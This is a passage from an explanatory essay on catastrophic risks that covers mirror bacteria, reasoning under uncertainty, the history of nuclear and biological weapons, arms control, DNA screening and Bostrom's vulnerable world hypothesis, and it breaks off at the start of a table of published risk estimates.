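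In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, said that a mirror bacterium would be at a "gross competitive disadvantage" and would not survive well. Much of the food in nature has the wrong handedness for it. Adamala and colleagues accept this disadvantage but think freedom from predators might outweigh it. Nobody has measured either effect for a living mirror cell.

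At the National Academies workshop in September 2025, participants listed many other open questions, including how quickly an immune system would respond to mirror cells, whether predators would eat the cells, and whether the cells could compete with ordinary microbes. One speaker suggested that natural barriers might prevent anyone from making a mirror organism. Participants also raised survivorship bias. Biologists study how microbes survive by looking at the ones that have succeeded, which could make survival look easier than it is for a new organism. These were individual opinions, and the National Academies did not endorse them.

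Ellington, who also spoke at the workshop, doubted that mirror bacteria would thrive, but suggested that making one crucial component might be a line scientists should not cross.

Governments and international bodies have mostly supported a narrow ban. The UK Government Office for Science's *What are the main risks and opportunities* (2025), notes from a meeting of experts, called for a clear distinction between mirror components and anything that can reproduce. The summary published with it, *Mirror life* (2025), said that a total ban could end useful work on medicines and materials. In February 2026, WHO concluded that mirror life could plausibly cause catastrophic harm and that it had few foreseeable benefits. In March, the UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Mirror Life* called the risks "extraordinarily high" and proposed a global forum to agree on red lines.

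This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the reviews did not each investigate the biology independently. WHO's account relies heavily on the 2024 paper. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a report from the research organisation RAND, start from the experts' assessment, and one of them, Matthew Nicotra, also co-wrote the 2024 paper. Their own argument is that governments cannot wait for warning signs, because there are few reliable ones and containment might become impossible as soon as somebody creates mirror life. They want the United States to promise never to do so, even if it suspects others of trying, and to work with China on prevention.

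There is probably still time to act. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reports that many scientists think people will eventually be able to make mirror organisms. Adamala and colleagues estimated in 2024 that this was at least a decade away, and experts cited in Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* expected it to take decades. Several American funders have confirmed that they will not pay for attempts, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. Two contributors to Think Global Health argue that restraint by scientists will not be enough without lasting policy. At a 2026 panel described in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1*, the science adviser Gérard Escher preferred a few narrow red lines to sweeping global rules, partly because public discussion can move faster than the science.

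### Does ignorance count as evidence?

Concluding that something is dangerous because nobody has proved it safe is a fallacy called an argument from ignorance. The known-unknowns argument avoids this fallacy only if its conclusion is modest.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, shows why:

odds of danger after learning that nobody knows = odds before × P(nobody knows | dangerous) / P(nobody knows | harmless)

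Nobody has made mirror bacteria, so nobody would yet know for certain whether they were dangerous, even if they were. This uncertainty is about equally likely whether they are dangerous or harmless, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the uncertainty should not change the odds of danger. Someone who started with odds of 1 to 99 should keep them. Evidence for danger has to come from somewhere else, such as the experiments in which mirror proteins failed to provoke antibodies.

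Adamala and colleagues are recommending a decision when they move from "cannot rule out" to "should not be created", though the move may look like the fallacy. They base the recommendation partly on the harm being irreversible and the benefits small. Drug makers can produce mirror molecules without mirror bacteria. A commenter in an online discussion, *Biological risk from the mirror world*, contrasts mirror life with fossil fuels and nuclear weapons, which people keep because they find them useful. If mirror bacteria were the only way to cure a common cancer, the choice would be much harder under the same uncertainty.

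Biologists also know more than the argument implies, because they have been altering organisms since the 1970s without causing a global catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that they have made a million different altered organisms. If each had a chance p of causing a catastrophe, the probability of avoiding one so far would be (1 − p)^1,000,000. This falls below 5 per cent when p is greater than about 3 in a million, so p is probably lower than that. The record is reassuring about the next organism of a similar kind, but it provides very little evidence about a mirror bacterium, which would be unlike any of them, or about an organism designed to do harm.

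### Can the argument rule anything out?

The known-unknowns argument can easily be applied to too many technologies. *The Bioethicist Who Cried "Synthetic Biology"* sets out a related argument about terrorism, jokingly using "Technology X" in place of the technology's name to show that bioethicists have made nearly the same argument about simple bacterial cultures, recombinant DNA, synthetic biology and gene editing.

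The argument needs a further premise, that the organism could plausibly cause a catastrophe. Without it, the argument would forbid biologists from making anything new, including a brewer's new strain of yeast, which also never evolved and has no formally proven limit on the harm it could do. Ord and colleagues relied on a similar judgement of plausibility when they dismissed the danger of dropping a pencil. The yeast has no plausible route to catastrophe, since people have lived with its close relatives for thousands of years. For mirror bacteria, immunologists and ecologists can describe a plausible route step by step and criticise it. Unknown unknowns by definition have no route to examine, so for them the argument can justify general preparation but not a ban on any particular organism.

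It should also be possible for evidence to prove a good argument wrong. The decisive experiment would be to make a mirror bacterium and see what it did, which is what Adamala and colleagues want to prevent. But researchers can test parts of the case with molecules that cannot reproduce. Participants at the National Academies workshop suggested studying how animals' immune systems respond to mirror components. If many of these caused a strong response, the fear of lethal infection would be much less convincing. *Gap consolidation of the mirror life evidence base* (Fady, Winthrope and colleagues, 2026), published by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, lists gaps that researchers could fill without making mirror life easier to create. Reassuring results would still leave some doubt, because a living, evolving bacterium might behave differently from its parts.

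### Unknown defences

If there are undiscovered ways to cause disease, there may also be undiscovered ways to prevent it, and the same advances in biology could help people find both. Anyone who counts only the unknown dangers will exaggerate the risk.

John Glass, another author of the 2024 paper, told Scientific American that none of the authors had thought of a countermeasure effective enough to save the biosphere. Their failure is relevant because they include experts in several fields, but it does not prove that no such countermeasure exists. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Nielsen (2023) warns that pessimists easily confuse not knowing a solution with there being none. He gives the example of the "population bomb" widely feared in the 1970s. Birth control, urbanisation and better food production prevented most of the expected disaster.

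Some defences would not depend on knowing the organism's biology. Heat, bleach and air filters work on bacteria of either handedness. WHO thinks a few existing antibiotics might work against mirror bacteria and that scientists should be able to develop vaccines. Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, also reports that scientists may now have a way to detect mirror life.

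But an organism spreads by itself, while people have to invent a defence, manufacture it and deliver it wherever it is needed. People can filter the air in a hospital but not in a forest, and they can't vaccinate every species of wild plant. WHO considers it probably impossible to protect all the affected species and the environment. The ignorance is therefore less balanced for mirror bacteria than for a disease that infects only humans, because many potential victims are beyond the reach of any treatment.

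### Multiplying four guesses

One way to judge an unknown risk is to divide it into steps, guess the probability of each and multiply. The four numbers below are invented, and each assumes that the previous steps have happened:

- someone makes a mirror bacterium this century: 0.1
- it gets out of the laboratory, by accident or on purpose: 0.3
- it survives and spreads in the wild: 0.05
- it causes a global catastrophe: 0.2

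The probability of catastrophe is then 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.0003, or about 1 in 3,300. This figure is less precise than it looks, because modest changes to the guesses change it greatly when they all go in the same direction.

| Change to every guess | The four guesses | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Divided by 3 | 0.033, 0.1, 0.017, 0.067 | 1 in 270,000 |
| Halved | 0.05, 0.15, 0.025, 0.1 | 1 in 53,000 |
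| Unchanged | 0.1, 0.3, 0.05, 0.2 | 1 in 3,300 |
| Doubled | 0.2, 0.6, 0.1, 0.4 | 1 in 210 |
| Tripled | 0.3, 0.9, 0.15, 0.6 | 1 in 41 |

Two careful people could easily disagree by a factor of three about any of these guesses. If one person's guesses were all three times too low and the other's all three times too high, their answers would differ by a factor of more than 6,500. The errors won't necessarily cancel out, because they may share a cause. For example, someone who overestimates how well mirror bacteria avoid predators may also overestimate how well they avoid immune systems.

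A longer list of steps also tends to make a danger look smaller, because each extra step can only lower the result. Adding two more steps with a probability of 0.5 each would reduce the estimate from 0.0003 to 0.000075, even if they only described the old steps in more detail. The list covers only one kind of organism, so a complete estimate would have to add the probabilities for all the others, including those nobody has thought of.

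Calculations like this are more useful for finding out which facts matter. If Ellington is right and the chance of spreading in the wild is only 0.0005, the total falls to 3 in a million whatever immunologists discover. The calculations can also show whether a decision depends on the exact answer. If a global catastrophe would kill 800 million people, the expected number of deaths is about 3,000 at the lowest probability in the table and 19 million at the highest. Since mirror bacteria offer so little benefit, even the lowest figure is a reason not to make them. For research that might save millions of lives, such a wide range could leave the decision open.

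### Why nuclear weapons are different

Nuclear winter estimates also involve multiplying uncertain numbers, and the choice among published soot values can change the result more than a hundredfold. But the uncertainty starts later in the chain of events, because physicists understand the weapons. Governments have exploded about 2,000 in tests, know roughly how many remain, and can predict the blast and heat from each. The fires, soot and famine that would follow are much harder to predict, but researchers can study some of this without a nuclear war.

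The uncertainty about a new organism begins with whether it would work as a weapon. Nobody knows whether a mirror bacterium would grow outside a laboratory, or how many people it would kill if it did. People were once similarly unsure whether nuclear weapons would work. Admiral William Leahy, a senior American officer in the Second World War, predicted, speaking as an expert in explosives, that the atomic bomb would never go off. A single test proved him wrong. Testing could settle the question for the bomb because the explosion ended within seconds, but by the time a test showed that a mirror bacterium could survive in the wild, it might be impossible to remove.

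Physicists could also put a limit on the worst result of a nuclear explosion. Even on their most pessimistic assumptions, it would not ignite the atmosphere. Biologists have no equivalent calculation, because they know of no law that limits how lethal or contagious an organism can be. If they assume the worst at every step, as the physicists did, they get a disease that kills everyone.

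## Who could cause such a catastrophe, and what has prevented it so far?

Only governments have built nuclear weapons, and they also ran the largest biological weapons programmes. A few small groups have wanted to kill on a vast scale, but they lacked the materials or the skill. Deterrence, treaties and control of dangerous materials have helped prevent a catastrophe, and luck probably has too. These restraints work much better against a government than against a skilled group that wants to spread a disease and doesn't fear retaliation.

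### Materials and skill

A nuclear weapon needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are very hard to make. The energy itself is cheap. A 1-kiloton explosion releases about 1.2 million kilowatt-hours, which Nielsen prices at roughly $50,000 as electricity. The Manhattan Project, which built the first bombs, cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars, mostly for the factories that produced the plutonium and enriched uranium.

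Nine states now have nuclear weapons. Bostrom notes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that no terrorist group or other private organisation is thought ever to have had one. Designing a bomb may be easier than getting the fissile material for it. Ted Taylor, a leading American weapon designer, believed that a crude bomb could be alarmingly simple, and Nielsen recounts in a later essay that Taylor's remarks led at least two people to draw up plausible designs. As far as anyone knows, nobody built them, perhaps because nobody could get the material.

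Someone who could never build a bomb might still be able to start a nuclear war. Bostrom cites former war planner Daniel Ellsberg's claim that, for much of the Cold War, American presidents let officers several ranks down the chain of command order a launch. During the August 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev, the plotters held all three briefcases that Soviet leaders used to authorise an attack.

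Biological work needs far less equipment, and most of that equipment is also used to make medicines and vaccines, so owning it isn't evidence of bad intent. The 2018 National Academies study put re-creating known viruses in its highest group of concerns. It rated the technology a high concern because it was cheap and improving, but rated concern about who could do the work as medium because of the skill and resources needed. For bacteria, both ratings were low. The first laboratory to build a bacterium from synthesised DNA was delayed for months by one wrong letter among about a million. John Glass, who worked there, told the study's committee that making a bacterium was "very hard and expensive".

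One experienced person can still do harm. In 2001 somebody posted anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, killing five people. About 30,000 others took preventive medicine, and decontamination cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory, who died before any trial. A later scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone did not prove he was the sender. Anthrax rarely spreads from person to person, which limited the number of victims.

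### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1972 it signed the treaty banning such weapons, then expanded its work through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme, and they learned to produce several pathogens, including those that cause anthrax and smallpox, in enormous quantities.

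In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and many foreign experts believed them for years. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992. By then a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, had defected to Britain and described the programme. The Soviet government had hidden a huge illegal programme for well over a decade, despite a fatal accident in a large city.

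The programme's scientists also tried to make pathogens more dangerous than those in nature. As far as is publicly known, they had only limited success, and the weapons ready for use were mainly natural diseases. Money, staff and official support were not enough for them to do better at the time. But genetic engineering was young in the 1970s and 1980s, so we can't infer from their record what a programme of that size could do with modern tools.

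### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious movement, founded in 1987, whose leaders came to want the end of the world. Nielsen says it had more than 10,000 members by the mid-1990s, many of them young and well educated, some with scientific training. The leaders first predicted a nuclear war that would kill most of humanity and spare their followers. After failing to win seats in the 1990 election, they began trying to cause the apocalypse. They bought a sheep station in Australia to look for uranium, but never came close to getting a nuclear weapon.

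Aum's chemical programme can fairly be called "especially successful", but its biological programme cannot, though Nielsen uses the phrase for both. Aum's members tried several times to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin in and around Tokyo, and nobody is known to have died as a result. Their anthrax strain was too weak to cause disease.

They did manage to make sarin, a nerve gas. They killed eight people with it in Matsumoto in 1994. In March 1995 they released a hurriedly made, impure batch on crowded Tokyo subway trains, killing 14 people and leaving thousands more in need of treatment. Nielsen quotes a historian's claim that police found enough sarin to kill more than four million people, but it could kill that many only if every lethal dose reached a different person.

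Aum had strong intent, plenty of money and years with little police interference. Its biological weapons program failed partly because its leaders valued loyalty over competence and few members had relevant experience. A better-run group might have done more harm with the same resources.

### Can skill keep the danger away?

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people learn by doing and can't fully write down, like a baker's sense of when dough is ready. Kathleen Vogel and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who have studied past weapons programmes, argue that it is a much bigger barrier to biological weapons than equipment or published information. When Soviet managers moved production of an existing anthrax weapon to a new plant in Kazakhstan, the staff needed several years to make it work, even with written instructions and experienced colleagues.

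Aum's failure fits this argument, as does the trouble that well-funded civilian laboratories have repeating one another's experiments. But the need for tacit knowledge doesn't stop people who already have it, and universities train more of them every year. Companies also sell kits, machines and services that replace skilled work, and AI advice may replace some of the skill that is still needed.

The historical evidence also comes mainly from weapons that do not spread by themselves. The National Academies committee observed that production in bulk and delivery to the target were long considered the key barriers. Both matter less for a contagious disease, since the victims pass it on. So although the Soviet and Japanese cases support the view that the need for skill has been the main barrier so far, they can't show how long it will remain one.

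### Deterrence

Deterrence works if a government expects any attack to bring unbearable retaliation. By the mid-1960s both superpowers had nuclear weapons, especially on submarines, that could survive a surprise attack, so neither could expect to win by striking first. Bostrom writes that before then, American war plans leaned much more towards a pre-emptive strike in a crisis.

This stability depends on technology. A former commander of the US Pacific Fleet said that for part of the Cold War the US could identify individual Soviet submarines and knew exactly where they were. If Soviet leaders had realised this, they would have had a reason to fire their missiles before losing them.

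80,000 Hours' *Nuclear weapons* describes other ways for deterrence to fail. A country with good missile defences might expect to survive retaliation. Leaders who are losing a conventional war, or are about to lose power, may think holding back would be worse than attacking. A leader might also act on a false alarm.

No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Deterrence could explain this, but so could a moral taboo or the lack of anything worth such a war. Fighting between nuclear powers provides better evidence for deterrence. Chinese and Soviet troops clashed on their border in 1969, and India and Pakistan fought in 1999 and again in 2025. All three conflicts stayed limited, although that is too few to establish a rule.

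Deterrence is weaker for engineered pathogens. A contagious disease would probably reach the attacker's own people, which gives a government good reason not to release one but would not deter a group that wants everyone to die. Retaliation also requires knowing whom to punish, and the National Academies committee warned that investigators might be unable to tell an attack with a re-created virus from a natural outbreak.

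### Two decisions

On 27 October 1962, near the height of the Cuban Missile Crisis, American warships trapped the Soviet submarine B-59 in the Atlantic and dropped small practice charges to make it surface. The Americans did not know that the submarine carried a nuclear torpedo about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The crew could not hear from Moscow and did not know whether war had begun. Their batteries were running down, the air was foul, and the temperature in parts of the boat had risen above 45°C.

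According to Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on the submarine B-59, its captain, Valentin Savitsky, decided that war might already have started and ordered his men to prepare the nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, the flotilla's chief of staff, persuaded him to wait, and the submarine surfaced and eventually sailed away. Arkhipov happened to be travelling on B-59 rather than on one of the group's other submarines, which also carried nuclear torpedoes.

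Orlov told this story publicly only in 2002, and other Soviet submariners have doubted parts of it. If he was right, one man's presence mattered a great deal, because the weapon was on the boat and nobody in Moscow could have intervened. Nobody knows what President Kennedy would have done after losing ships to a nuclear explosion. He had chosen not to retaliate at once when Soviet forces shot down an American aircraft over Cuba earlier that day.

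The second case began shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, in a bunker south of Moscow. Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel, was the duty officer for a new satellite system for detecting American missile launches. A siren sounded and his screen reported one missile, then four more. Relations with the United States were very bad because the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard less than four weeks earlier.

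Petrov had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reasoned that the Americans would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he knew the system had faults. He reported a false alarm, although he later said he had been far from sure. Investigators traced the alarm to sunlight reflected from high clouds, which the satellites had registered as rocket flames.

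Petrov did not control any weapons. If he had reported an attack, several senior officers and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, would still have had to believe it, and ground radar would have shown no missiles a few minutes later. His decision removed a serious danger, but there were further chances to catch the mistake, which may not have been true in 1962.

Scholars disagree about how to interpret such cases. Bostrom cites some who think the world needed a lot of luck to avoid nuclear war, and others, including Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, who think the danger was always very low. The same event can support either view. Arkhipov's intervention was lucky if he was on board by chance, but a sceptic can say that navies put several senior officers on board so that one of them will object. To settle this, we would need to know how often other officers in his position would have agreed to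 fire, and there have been very few such cases.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the mid-1970s. Only nine countries have them in 2026, probably in part because of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that nobody diverts material from civilian reactors and factories. In return, the treaty's five recognised nuclear powers promise to negotiate disarmament.

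Inspection is possible because fissile material is scarce and the plants that make it are large. South Africa secretly built six bombs, dismantled them, and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Inspectors were then able to check its account of how much material it had made. But Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited the sites it had declared. The International Atomic Energy Agency got stronger powers after that failure. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

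Detecting a violation does not determine what happens next. In June 2025 the IAEA's board declared that Iran was breaking its obligations. The next day Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites, and the United States soon joined.

The treaty is only part of the reason so few countries have nuclear weapons. Many countries that could have built a bomb, such as Germany and Japan, have American promises of protection, and others may have thought a bomb too expensive. If those promises become less believable, preventing the spread of nuclear weapons will depend more on the treaty than it has so far.

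### No limits on the largest arsenals

Since 5 February 2026, for the first time in more than 50 years, no treaty has limited the American and Russian arsenals. New START had limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) reports that President Putin offered to keep to these limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump did not take up the offer and wanted a new treaty to include China.

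China refuses to join a wider nuclear arms treaty. Its arsenal has grown from about 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Russia says a wider treaty should also cover Britain and France.

The United States and Russia stopped inspections under New START in 2020 because of COVID-19, long before the treaty ended, and never resumed them. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation and stopped sharing the required data, while promising to respect the limits. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) puts each country's stock at roughly 4,000 warheads, of which about 1,700 are deployed. The deployed figure is above the treaty's limit of 1,550 partly because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry, so the excess isn't evidence of cheating.

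Each country could therefore add warheads from its reserve of more than 2,000 faster than it could build new ones. The loss of information may matter just as much, because a government that can't see what its rival is doing has to plan for the worst.

Arms-control negotiations have barely started. In September 2026 the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). On 19 November Trump, Putin and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and declared that nuclear war must never be fought. They promised to discuss nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals.

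### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. Nearly every country belongs to it, but it has no inspectors. Negotiators spent years on a system of visits and declarations until the United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets.

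The Soviet programme is the clearest evidence that a promise alone does not stop a determined government. American officials say that Russia and North Korea still have offensive programmes, which both countries deny. Without inspections, outsiders have little way to tell who is right.

Inspecting for biological weapons would be harder than inspecting for nuclear weapons because a vaccine factory and a weapons factory can use the same equipment, but inspections can still expose a weapons program. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors with unusually strong powers found that Iraq had imported far more material for growing bacteria than its hospitals could use, and in 1995 they forced it to admit that it had made biological weapons. Few governments would accept such intrusive inspections unless they had lost a war.

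The convention still does some good. No government openly claims a right to biological weapons, so any programme has to stay secret, which makes it harder to recruit scientists and train soldiers. Because the convention is a treaty between governments, it does less to stop a group like Aum, though it does require each member to ban such work under its own laws.

### Screening DNA orders

Biologists routinely buy custom-made DNA from companies, many of which compare each order with the genomes of dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is. In 2018 the National Academies committee called this screening a weak barrier, mainly because it was voluntary and American rules could not bind companies abroad. Screening against a list can also miss dangers that are not on it. The committee nonetheless thought screening might be one of the only practical ways to deter someone from re-creating a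 known virus.

A 2024 American framework required scientists with federal funding to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen orders. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a law that would make screening compulsory in the European Union, but it would need approval from the European Parliament and the member states to take effect. At the start of 2026, screening was still voluntary in most of the world.

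Nobody knows how many attacks screening has prevented, because would-be attackers who give up leave no record. Screening probably does most to stop people with little skill, who would often have failed anyway for lack of tacit knowledge. But the two barriers together protect better than either alone, and screening costs little compared with a pandemic.

### The urn of inventions

Bostrom asks what would happen if a future technology made all these restraints useless. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that destroys the civilisation that invents it, either always or unless people take extraordinary measures. People have not drawn a black ball so far, which he attributes to luck rather than careful policy, and they have no way to uninvent a technology.

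His best-known example is "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Suppose he had found that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. This is physically impossible, but no one could have been sure of that in 1933.

Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret, but to persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the secret. If each person who knew it had a 3 per cent chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one of ten people would do so would be 1 − 0.97^10, or 26 per cent. With 100 people, it would be 95 per cent.

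Governments might then try to ban physics research or confiscate glass and batteries. Bostrom expects that extortionists, fanatics or people who were merely curious would destroy many cities anyway. In his optimistic version, survivors live without electricity under constant surveillance. In his pessimistic version, order collapses, and anyone who rebuilds civilisation faces the same danger.

The vulnerable world hypothesis generalises this story. It holds that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

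- governments cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing serious crimes
- no institution can reliably solve global problems when countries' vital interests conflict
- people and governments have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom calls the last few the "apocalyptic residual". If they were one person in a million, there would be 8,000 of them today. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or the loss of half the world's economic output for more than a decade. A world could therefore be vulnerable in his sense without facing extinction.

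### Four ways to be vulnerable

The hypothesis can be true even if destruction does not become easy. Bostrom describes four kinds of vulnerability and illustrates most of them with an example from an imaginary history.

| Type | Example | Why disaster is likely | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nukes | Almost anyone can cause mass destruction, and a few people want to | Policing that stops nearly every attempt |
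| 2a | Safe first strike | Powerful governments gain by attacking first | An authority that can restrain governments |
| 2b | Worse global warming | Many people each gain from doing a little damage | Enforced rules in every country |
| 0 | Surprising strangelets | A technology that seems safe has a hidden danger | More caution before the first use |

In the last example, a physics experiment unexpectedly turns the Earth into an exotic form of matter. Physicists have analysed this possibility and consider it negligible. Today's nuclear arsenals are closest to type 2a, because only a few governments have them and what happens depends on those governments' incentives. A pathogen that a small group could make would be type 1.

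A weapon that does more harm can threaten civilisation even if it is harder to make. Bostrom imagines five fairly skilled people working together for a year. Most cities would probably survive if such a team could make one small nuclear bomb. If it could instead make a disease that killed billions, civilisation would probably last only a few years, because a single success would be enough to end it.

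Reducing the number of people who want mass destruction would help less than one might expect. Suppose the number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation is unknown, but is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range between 1 and 100,000. With 8,000 potential attackers, the chance that they are enough is log₁₀(8,000)/5, or 78 per cent. Halving their number to 4,000 reduces the chance only to 72 per cent. This is why Bostrom prefers preventing attacks to changing people's minds. The calculation assumes that every potential attacker would act and succeed, but Aum Shinrikyo's record suggests that many would fail.

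### Recipes for ruin and friendly worlds

Nielsen uses the term "recipe for ruin" for a cheap, simple way to make something that could end humanity or kill most people, and that governments could hardly control. It corresponds to the worst form of Bostrom's type 1. Nobody knows of such a recipe, though Nielsen regards an engineered virus and mirror bacteria as candidates.

Nielsen contrasts the vulnerable world with a "friendly world", in which it is extremely unlikely that any technology will make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if governance stays as weak as it is now. He thinks of the two as ends of a scale, and a world with a moderate chance of producing such a technology would fall between them.

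Nielsen argues that most scientists and investors behave as if the world were friendly, often without having considered the alternative. He used to assume this himself. If they are right, it makes sense to encourage nearly all basic research and ban only particular harmful products, such as leaded petrol. In a vulnerable world, some basic research might be too dangerous to publish or even to do.

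How easy it is to cause a catastrophe depends on defences as well as physics. How much harm a virus does depends on people's immune systems, and a fire is less dangerous in a city with fire engines and building codes. A society might therefore make itself safer by developing defences before dangerous technologies. Bostrom calls this differential technological development, and his examples of protective technology include better monitoring of outbreaks. Nielsen adds that markets supply too little of this protection, because a company that makes everyone safer cannot charge everyone for it.

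### Is the world becoming more vulnerable?

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* on Overcoming Bias, doubts that small groups are becoming more destructive. He had seen no data showing such a trend for guns, bombs, poisons, germs or computer hacking. He quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that a nuclear bomb and an assault rifle had about the same theoretical lethality per dollar. Nuclear bombs also need large teams to support them.

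This is good evidence against a steady increase, but weaker evidence against a sudden one. Nobody could have predicted Hiroshima from a chart of explosives up to 1944. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the world is vulnerable, and says only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is not.

The hypothesis is also hard to test. Finding a recipe for ruin would show that one exists, but with terrible consequences, while failing to find one would give little evidence about technologies nobody has imagined. Nielsen accepts this but thinks evidence can still make the hypothesis more or less plausible. Hanson worries that governments make bad policy when they focus on extreme and unlikely scenarios, since there are equally extreme scenarios in which a powerful government is the danger.

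### The price of prevention

Bostrom concludes that only two changes would protect the world against most black balls: policing that can stop almost any individual, and global governance that can restrain any country. To show what such policing might require, he imagines a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a device around their neck with cameras and microphones. Computers examine the recordings as they arrive and pass anything suspicious to officials, who can send the police. At $140 per person a year, monitoring eight billion people would cost about $1.1 trillion.

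Bostrom acknowledges that such a system could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority suppress everyone else. A world government would add to the danger, because if bad leaders took control of it, no rival country could show people an alternative or help them escape. The result could be permanent tyranny, which is itself an existential catastrophe.

He replies that the danger may come too quickly for people to build protection once they see it. An ordinary scientific paper might turn out to explain how to cause mass destruction, leaving governments only days or hours to respond. He suggests building a surveillance system in advance and leaving it mostly unused, with safeguards that require several independent bodies to agree before anyone can see the recordings. Building it carefully in calm times might prevent a more brutal version from being built in a crisis. He thinks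 some remaining risk of tyranny might be worth accepting, but he doesn't decide whether the benefits outweigh the risks overall.

Whether surveillance is worth the risk of tyranny depends on the catastrophe it would prevent. Suppose a permanent tyranny would be 50 times as bad as a catastrophe that kills 15 per cent of people and allows recovery. Surveillance that raised the chance of tyranny by one percentage point would then have to lower the chance of the catastrophe by more than 50 points to be worthwhile. If the black ball would cause extinction, the two harms might be similar, and the case for surveillance would be much stronger. Bostrom's hypothesis is easier to believe because he sets his threshold well below extinction, but that lower threshold also makes surveillance harder to justify.

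The history of biological weapons also counts against relying on surveillance. The Soviet Union watched its citizens closely while its government ran the largest illegal biological weapons programme. Bostrom concedes that domestic surveillance could worsen conflict between governments, and that global governance would have to address that conflict. Aum operated for years even though Japanese police had good reason to suspect it, so ordinary investigation might have stopped the group without mass surveillance.

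Nielsen is uneasy about Bostrom's remedy but does not dismiss it. He proposes looking for "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic threats while guaranteeing people at least as much liberty as they have today. He uses "provably" to mean with very strong safeguards, since no one can prove mathematically how officials will behave. He finds it encouraging that most past surveillance systems had little outside oversight, because this leaves many obvious improvements to try. He has not yet described a working design.

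Bostrom suggests starting with narrower measures, such as background checks for staff in certain laboratories, better tracking of key materials, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA for everyone else. These would help if the next dangerous technology still required unusual materials or skill, as nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens have so far, but they would not protect against an invention as simple as easy nukes.

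## How likely are these catastrophes, and how far can the estimates be trusted?

Nobody knows how likely these catastrophes are. Published estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe, mostly over about a century, range from less than one in a billion to about one in five for nuclear war, from one in a million to one in 30 for engineered pathogens, and from close to zero to one in two for AI. Most are personal judgements, and those that come from calculations also rely on at least one guess, which often determines the result.

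### The main estimates

Aird (2020) collected dozens of estimates in a public database and warned that many of the people who made them had probably seen one another's figures. Some of the estimates are for human extinction and others are for any existential catastrophe, and they cover periods from one year to five centuries.

The earliest figures in the table below are medians from an informal survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford. In 2015 Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong estimated the chance that everyone would die or that civilisation would collapse and never recover. Toby Ord's figures come from his book *The Precipice* (2020). Fodor (2020) replied that Ord had dramatically overestimated the danger from AI and engineered pandemics. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 collected forecasts from experts and "superforecasters" (people with an unusually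 good record on short-range questions). The lowest nuclear figure comes from Vasco Grilo, who writes about catastrophic risk, and the last row comes from 80,000 Hours' guide to nuclear weapons.

| Who and when | Period | Outcome | Nuclear war | Engineered pathogens | AI |
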